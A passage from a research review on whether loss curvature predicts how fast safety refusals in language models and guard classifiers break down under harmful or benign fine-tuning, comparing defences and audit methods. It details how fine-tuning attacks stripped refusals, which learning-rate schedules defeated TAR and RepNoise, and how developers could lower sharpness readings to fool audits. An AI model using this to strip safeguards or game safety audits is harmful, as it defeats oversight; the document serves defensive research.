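BECON delays the effects of harmful training more than it prevents them. With purely harmful data, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after 5 passes to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased it from 1.0% to 34.3%. These figures come from single runs, which can mislead because results vary with the random seed. With RepNoise, a rival defence, the share after 20 passes was 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9% in three runs that differed only in seed. The experiments also show little about whether BECON helps with benign tuning, because there was almost no damage to prevent.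 When the maths data contained nothing harmful, 1.9% of answers were harmful with BECON and 2.1% without it.

### Defences that act on hidden states or gradients

Vaccine, which Huang, Hu and Liu introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to make safety training withstand later changes. It resembles SAM but perturbs the model's hidden states instead of its weights. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes it as limiting how far harmful fine-tuning shifts the hidden states for harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues tested Vaccine with fine-tuning data that was one-fifth harmful. It did better than ordinary safety training in only three of nine combinations of model and dataset. On Gemma-2-9B with film reviews it did clearly worse, with 51.7% harmful answers against 40.8%. The tests didn't measure the curvature of Vaccine's models, so they can't show whether the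 models were flat but flatness didn't help, or whether they were never flat.

Wang, Zhu and Wang's method, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data points against the gradient on harmless data. Fine-tuning the model on harmful answers then also damages its general abilities, and a long enough attack leaves it producing gibberish. The training uses differences of gradients to avoid computing the Hessian, but its target is the angle between two gradients. A sharpness measurement is not designed to detect this kind of protection.

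The largest recovery comes from guard models, which screen requests before they reach another AI system. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tuned Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter guard from IBM, on 2,000 Alpaca examples using a form of LoRA. Before tuning, the model refused 17 of 20 test prompts (85%), and afterward it refused none. When the same tuning included a penalty on changes to safety-related hidden states, it refused 15 (75%).

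All 20 of the tuned guard's outputs were "ambiguous", neither refusing nor helping, and its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts had become practically identical. This looks more like a general breakdown than the usual switch from refusing to complying. The keyword test is also a poor fit for classifiers. It counted LlamaGuard, which normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", as refusing only 5% of the time before tuning and 15% afterwards.

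Hossain and colleagues describe their penalty as weighted by Fisher information and aware of curvature, but the formula averages the squared size of the hidden state along each direction and uses no gradient of the model's outputs. If the hidden state always has the value 10 along some direction, that direction gets a weight of 100 even if the answer doesn't depend on it. The experiment is therefore evidence that holding hidden states in place can preserve a guard's behaviour, but it doesn't tell us about the Fisher matrix. Like adaptive SAM in the Alpaca runs, the penalty also has to be applied during the downstream tuning.

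### Flat for survival, sharp for resistance

Developers have reason to flatten the safety loss if they want refusals to survive changes to the weights, and to make the harmful loss sharp or ill-conditioned if they want harmful training to be slow. A model could in principle have both properties because these are different losses, but the two are not independent near a refusal.

The earlier one-weight model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies. Its refusal loss, −log p, and harmful loss, −log(1 − p), both have curvature p(1 − p), so neither can be flat while the other is sharp. But their slopes can differ greatly. At p = 0.99, the slope has magnitude 0.01 for the refusal loss and 0.99 for the harmful loss, so harmful training starts on an almost maximal slope even though both losses have low curvature. In a real model, the two curvatures are less closely linked because refusals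 and harmful answers continue with different words. For the first word of the reply, however, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is the same whichever word is the target.

As with rescaled weights, the effect of sharpness depends on how the fine-tuner sets the learning rate η. Suppose the downstream and safety losses both have sharpness λ along some direction, the downstream loss has slope 1 in that direction, and the model starts at the minimum of the safety loss. One step of gradient descent then moves the weights by η along that direction and raises the safety loss by ½λη².

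| Learning rate | Damage when sharpness is 100 | Damage when sharpness is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| One over the sharpness | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The sharp model loses a hundred times as much as the flatter one when the learning rate is fixed, but only a hundredth as much when the learning rate is tuned to the curvature. An alarm triggered by high sharpness would therefore correctly identify the more vulnerable model when a customer copies a standard recipe, but the wrong one when an attacker adjusts the learning rate to each model.

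The experiments fit this picture because methods with opposite aims both delayed relearning. Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON on the hazardous-biology task with the same Zephyr model. After relearning on 60 examples, accuracy was 36% with BECON, 55% in the SAM experiment, and 63% in both studies when neither method was used. The two set-ups may differ in detail, but BECON, which is meant to raise the largest curvature, did at least as well as SAM, which is meant to lower it.

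The methods all penalize slope. SAM adds approximately ρ‖g‖ to the unlearning loss, where g is the gradient of that loss, and BECON's plateau term is approximately ρ times the length of the harmful gradient. Fan and colleagues model the relearning loss as the negative of the unlearning loss. Under that assumption the two gradients are equally long, so both penalties have the same effect. Small harmful gradients may therefore explain the delay better than curvature in either direction. An auditor could measure these gradients with one gradient computation, but a small slope at the starting point can't be used to predict the slope fifty steps later.

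Curvature itself is mostly an assumption in this work, as the table shows.

| Study | Intended change | When | Curvature measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Flatter | During downstream tuning | Not in the adaptive SAM or LoRA runs |
| Fan and colleagues | Flatter | Before release | Loss plotted along two random directions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ill-conditioned for the harmful task | Before release | Condition numbers for a last linear layer on image and tabular data |
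| Nguyen and colleagues | Ill-conditioned, with small slopes | Before release | One LoRA module in a 0.6-billion-parameter model |
| Hossain and colleagues | Safety-related hidden states held in place | During downstream tuning | None; the "Fisher" weights are average squared activations |

It would be fairly easy to test directly whether curvature affects how well refusals survive benign tuning. A developer could give two copies of a model the same safety training, but apply SAM to the refusal loss in only one, and stop when both refuse equally often and equally confidently. The developer would then compute the true Fisher matrix on new harmful requests to check whether SAM had made that copy flatter, and put both copies through the same benign tuning at several learning rates and with several seeds. If the flatter copy kept more of its refusals at every learning rate, the evidence that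 curvature is a cause would be much stronger.

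## Curvature compared with fine-tuning the model and testing it

An auditor's main alternative to measuring curvature is to test the model directly by fine-tuning a copy on ordinary data and counting the copy's refusals.

### The cost of each

An example-gradient is the work of computing one gradient on one example. Fine-tuning with the recipe of Guo and colleagues, which makes five passes over 100 examples, takes 500 example-gradients. Ten Lanczos steps on 100 refusals take 2,000, because each step needs two gradients on every example. The Lanczos run produces ten estimated eigenvalues, while fine-tuning produces a model whose behaviour the auditor can test.

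Testing adds to the computation the trial requires. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, sent each model 440 harmful requests and used a 7-billion-parameter judge model to classify whether each answer fulfilled the request. Suppose a training example has 150 tokens, an answer has 200, and the judge is as large as the tested model and processes 300 tokens per answer. A gradient takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so generating the answers takes about as much arithmetic as computing gradients for 200 training examples, and judging them about as much as for 290.

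| Procedure | Approximate cost in example-gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix from 100 refusals | 100 | Its largest eigenvalues |
| Lanczos, 10 steps on 100 refusals | 2,000 | Extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian |
| Lanczos, 1,200 steps on 100 refusals | 240,000 | Most of the spectrum |
| VISAGE, 4,800 answers with a keyword check | 2,100 | Average refusals under random weight noise |
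| One fine-tuning trial | 990 | Attack success rate after one run |
| Trial with five seeds and three answers per request | 9,800 | Attack success rate and its spread |

The fastest curvature reading therefore takes about a tenth of the computation of a single trial, and a Lanczos run takes about twice as much as a trial. For an 8-billion-parameter model, though, everything except the longest Lanczos run takes little computation. At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for the single H200 GPU that Guo and colleagues used, the arithmetic takes about 18 seconds for one trial and about three minutes for the repeated trial. Real runs take longer, because loading a model and generating text use a GPU inefficiently, but an auditor with one model to check has little reason to save computation.

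### Reusing one safety Fisher matrix

Measuring curvature reduces computation more when a developer has many datasets or checkpoints to screen. For 1,000 datasets, separate trials would take 990,000 example-gradients. With the stored Fisher matrix that Springer and colleagues propose, the developer would compute 100 gradients on refusals once and 100 on each dataset, or 100,100 in total.

This tenfold saving assumes that the gradient on a dataset can replace the finished weight change in the Overlap Score. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers would also save less, because it has to run the training anyway. Testing each finished model adds only about 490 example-gradients, and the result applies to the model the customer will receive.

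Logging curvature during safety training looks more practical. The larger safety-training run of Guo and colleagues made five passes over 10,000 examples, which took 50,000 example-gradients. Fifty Fisher readings during that run would add 10% to the computation, while fifty fine-tuning trials would double it. Readings from the same training recipe are also easier to compare, and a developer could use unusual readings to choose which checkpoints to fine-tune and test.

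Auditors can also measure curvature without collecting harmful answers, since a Fisher matrix on refusals requires only harmful requests and the model's refusals. If a fine-tuning trial breaks the refusals, the auditor is left with a compliant model and a file of harmful answers that somebody has to judge and keep secure, which is a real drawback when the requests are about weapons.

### How far a trial depends on seeds and settings

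Fine-tuning a model and testing it can also give misleading results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences against harmful fine-tuning that had performed well in their developers' own tests. RepNoise pushes a model's internal states for harmful content towards random noise. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attacks.

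The original test of RepNoise presented the harmful training examples in a fixed order. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them and repeated each attack with five seeds. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

TAR was meant to keep a model's score on questions about hazardous biology near 25%, the level of guessing. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated each attack five times, all three raised the score above 60% at least once.

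Small changes to the settings mattered as much as the seed. One attack on TAR raised the learning rate to its full value over 30 steps and sometimes failed. It succeeded much more consistently when the rate rose over 100 steps and then gradually declined. The defended model had extremely large gradients at the start, so Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that raising the rate too abruptly damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The way they ran the test also affected the score. When they put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full answers, the first version of TAR scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

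The safety of a model after benign fine-tuning also varies with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly with five seeds per set-up, which gave 150 checkpoints. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Results from repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before.

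Some published comparisons use too few requests to be reliable with this much noise. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defence ended with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a difference of two answers out of ten. The paper notes that several of the gaps between its methods are no larger than this. If a model refuses 30% of the time, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten requests and about 2 points with 440. Collecting more answers per request also reduces error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a model by one answer per request misclassifies 7.6% of requests, and recommends at least three.

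An auditor can reduce the random part of this variation by repeating the runs, which take minutes. The dependence on settings matters in practice, because fine-tuners will choose different learning rates, schedules and data. A curvature reading from the checkpoint alone can't reflect those choices. Curvature readings are also sensitive to their own settings, such as the finite-difference step and the choice of prompts.

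### What developers test before release

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI also measured refusals after further training, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI trained a near-final checkpoint of the 120-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science.

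OpenAI's researchers then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars might. The tuned versions performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, though it did not release the weights of the maliciously tuned versions.

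OpenAI assumed that a determined attacker could remove the refusals and measured what the model could do without them, not how brittle they were. It did not report how few examples were enough to remove the refusals, or whether benign tuning would have the same effect. A warning that refusals are brittle is of little use to a developer who already assumes they can be removed. It would be more useful for preventing accidents, such as a company unknowingly weakening the refusals of its own customer-service model.

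Other developers seem to have disclosed less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models comprehensively tested what their models could do once safeguards were removed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safety testing and staged releases for the company's open-weight Inkling models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues for audits with full access to a model, because testing only inputs and outputs can't assess the risks of modifying it.

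No laboratory, auditor or standards body appears to have published a release test that uses curvature. Granziol and Juarev suggest using curvature to monitor models, and Springer and colleagues suggest checks before, during and after fine-tuning.

### When almost every model fails

A warning is informative only if it doesn't apply to every model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, most of them harmful and two benign. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

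All six of Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals after 100 Alpaca examples, which suggests that full fine-tuning on benign data also leaves few models with their refusals intact. A yes-or-no flag is nearly useless when almost every model is brittle. Suppose 190 out of 200 models are brittle, and a flag marks 90% of the brittle ones and 20% of the sturdy ones. It marks 171 brittle models and 2 sturdy ones, so a marked model is brittle 98.8% of the time, compared with 95% for a model chosen at random. Of the 27 unmarked models, 19 are also brittle, so an auditor who assumed that unmarked models were sturdy would be wrong about 70% of them.

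A useful signal therefore has to rank models by how much they lose or how soon, which is possible only if the trials are mild enough for models to differ. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Under this attack, Booster, a defence that developers apply before release, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82. Using only the stronger attack would have hidden this difference and left almost no variation for a curvature score to predict.

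Models can also differ in when they fail. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful training, multiplied a safety score by a capability score at each point, and averaged the products over the run. A model that lasts 400 steps therefore ranks above one that fails after 50, even if they end up equally harmful.

Their safety score is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, so it is a poor measure of refusals. The TAR model's average safety score was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the questions correctly. Guessing should give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. For benign tuning, a simpler measure would be the number of training examples it takes for the attack success rate to pass 20%, along with a check that the model still works.

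Noise in the test results limits how well any predictor can correlate with them. The attack success rates of Guo and colleagues' six models after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If true differences between models are that large and the choice of seed adds a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the results of single runs. Averaging over five seeds would raise this maximum to 0.97.

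### Access to weights and safety data

Measuring curvature requires gradients and therefore the weights, so for a closed model only the developer, or an auditor with unusual access, could do it. A fine-tuning trial requires only a way to fine-tune the model and read its answers, so an outsider can test a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, although they could not control the process well enough to compare the results directly with those for open models.

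An auditor of an open model has the weights but usually not the safety data. Lacking that data matters less for measuring curvature than for measuring data similarity, because the auditor should measure curvature on new harmful requests anyway. If the developer measures the curvature, the auditor should at least choose the requests and check that the developer used the released weights.

### Lowering the number without strengthening the refusals

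A developer judged by sharpness could lower the reading in several ways, for example by rescaling pairs of weight matrices or by training repeatedly on refusals. Suppose a model's probability of refusing is a logistic function of one weight, and extra training raises it from 99% to 99.9%. The curvature falls tenfold, from 0.0099 to 0.001, while the log-odds of refusing rise only from 4.6 to 6.9. Fine-tuning that lowers the log-odds by 8 would make both versions more likely to comply than to refuse.

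If sharpness became a release criterion, even developers who didn't intend to cheat could produce many models like Guo and colleagues' Llama model, whose extra safety training lowered its measured sharpness but left its refusals brittle.

Developers can also prepare for a direct trial. TAR's simulated attacks were in effect such preparation, but the defence failed when the learning rate rose more slowly than in the attacks used to test it. An auditor can guard against such preparation by keeping the datasets and training settings secret and changing them between audits. A developer then has to make refusals last through many kinds of fine-tuning, which is the purpose of the audit. Keeping the prompts for a curvature reading secret protects less, because rescaling and overconfidence also lower sharpness on new prompts.

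### A study that could decide the matter

To test whether curvature predicts brittleness, researchers would need to record it for many models before fine-tuning any of them. A reasonable design would have five steps:

1. Collect 60 safety-trained checkpoints, ten from each of six model families, with different methods and amounts of safety training. Use pilot runs on other checkpoints to find downstream settings mild enough that some models keep most of their refusals.
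2. Measure the largest eigenvalue and the trace of each model's true Fisher matrix on new harmful requests, in ordinary units and in Adam's. For each downstream dataset, also measure the safety curvature along the optimiser's first update. Publish all the readings, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them, before continuing.
3. Fine-tune every checkpoint on the same four benign datasets, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, using five seeds each.
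4. Test refusals and general ability at several points in each run, with three answers per request and two different judges.
5. Choose the details of each score using five of the families, and calculate its rank correlation with the loss of refusals in the sixth. Repeat this with each family held out in turn.

The third step comes to 2,400 runs, about a third of the 7,560 in the main experiment of Hossain, Kowal and colleagues. It needs many models because rank correlations from small samples are very uncertain. If the true correlation is 0.6, a study of ten models would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 60 models, the interval would be about 0.41 to 0.74, or somewhat wider if models from the same family resemble each other.

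Holding out whole model families is important because patterns found in one family may not apply to another. In TamperBench, Qwen3 models with post-training were generally less harmful after tampering than their base models, while Llama 3 models with post-training were usually more harmful. A score fitted on one family could therefore rank models in the other in the wrong order.

The same runs should test the alternatives to curvature. One is a single fine-tuning trial on 100 Alpaca examples, which would have to predict the losses on the other three datasets. Others are the attack success rate before fine-tuning, a weight-noise score such as VISAGE and, where the safety data are available, the similarity between the safety data and the downstream data.

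The study should also include the model's initial loss on each dataset, which requires only forward passes. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This increased harmfulness far less than fine-tuning on the original answers did, so most of the damage may come from data that are new to the model. If the initial loss predicts the damage as well as directional curvature does, there is no need to compute the Fisher matrix.

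A high correlation with later damage would not be enough to justify curvature monitoring. Suppose the short trial correlates with later damage at 0.8 and curvature at 0.6. If the two measures correlate with each other at 0.75, adding curvature to the trial doesn't improve the prediction. If they correlate at only 0.3, using both raises the correlation with later damage from 0.8 to 0.88, and measuring curvature may be worthwhile.

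Researchers should analyse the ranking of datasets separately from the ranking of models. For each checkpoint, they could check whether curvature along the first update puts the four datasets in the right order. Four datasets have only 24 possible orderings, so curvature could easily get the order right by chance for one model, but not across 60. Correct orderings across the models would support reusing one Fisher matrix to screen many datasets, even if sharpness is useless for comparing models.

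Finally, the study should include decoys. The researchers could copy a few of the 60 checkpoints, lower the copies' sharpness by rescaling matrices or by repeating the same refusals many times, and put them through the same fine-tuning runs. If the copies' refusals fail just as soon as the originals' but a score ranks the copies as much sturdier, that score would be unsafe to use on a developer who knows about it.
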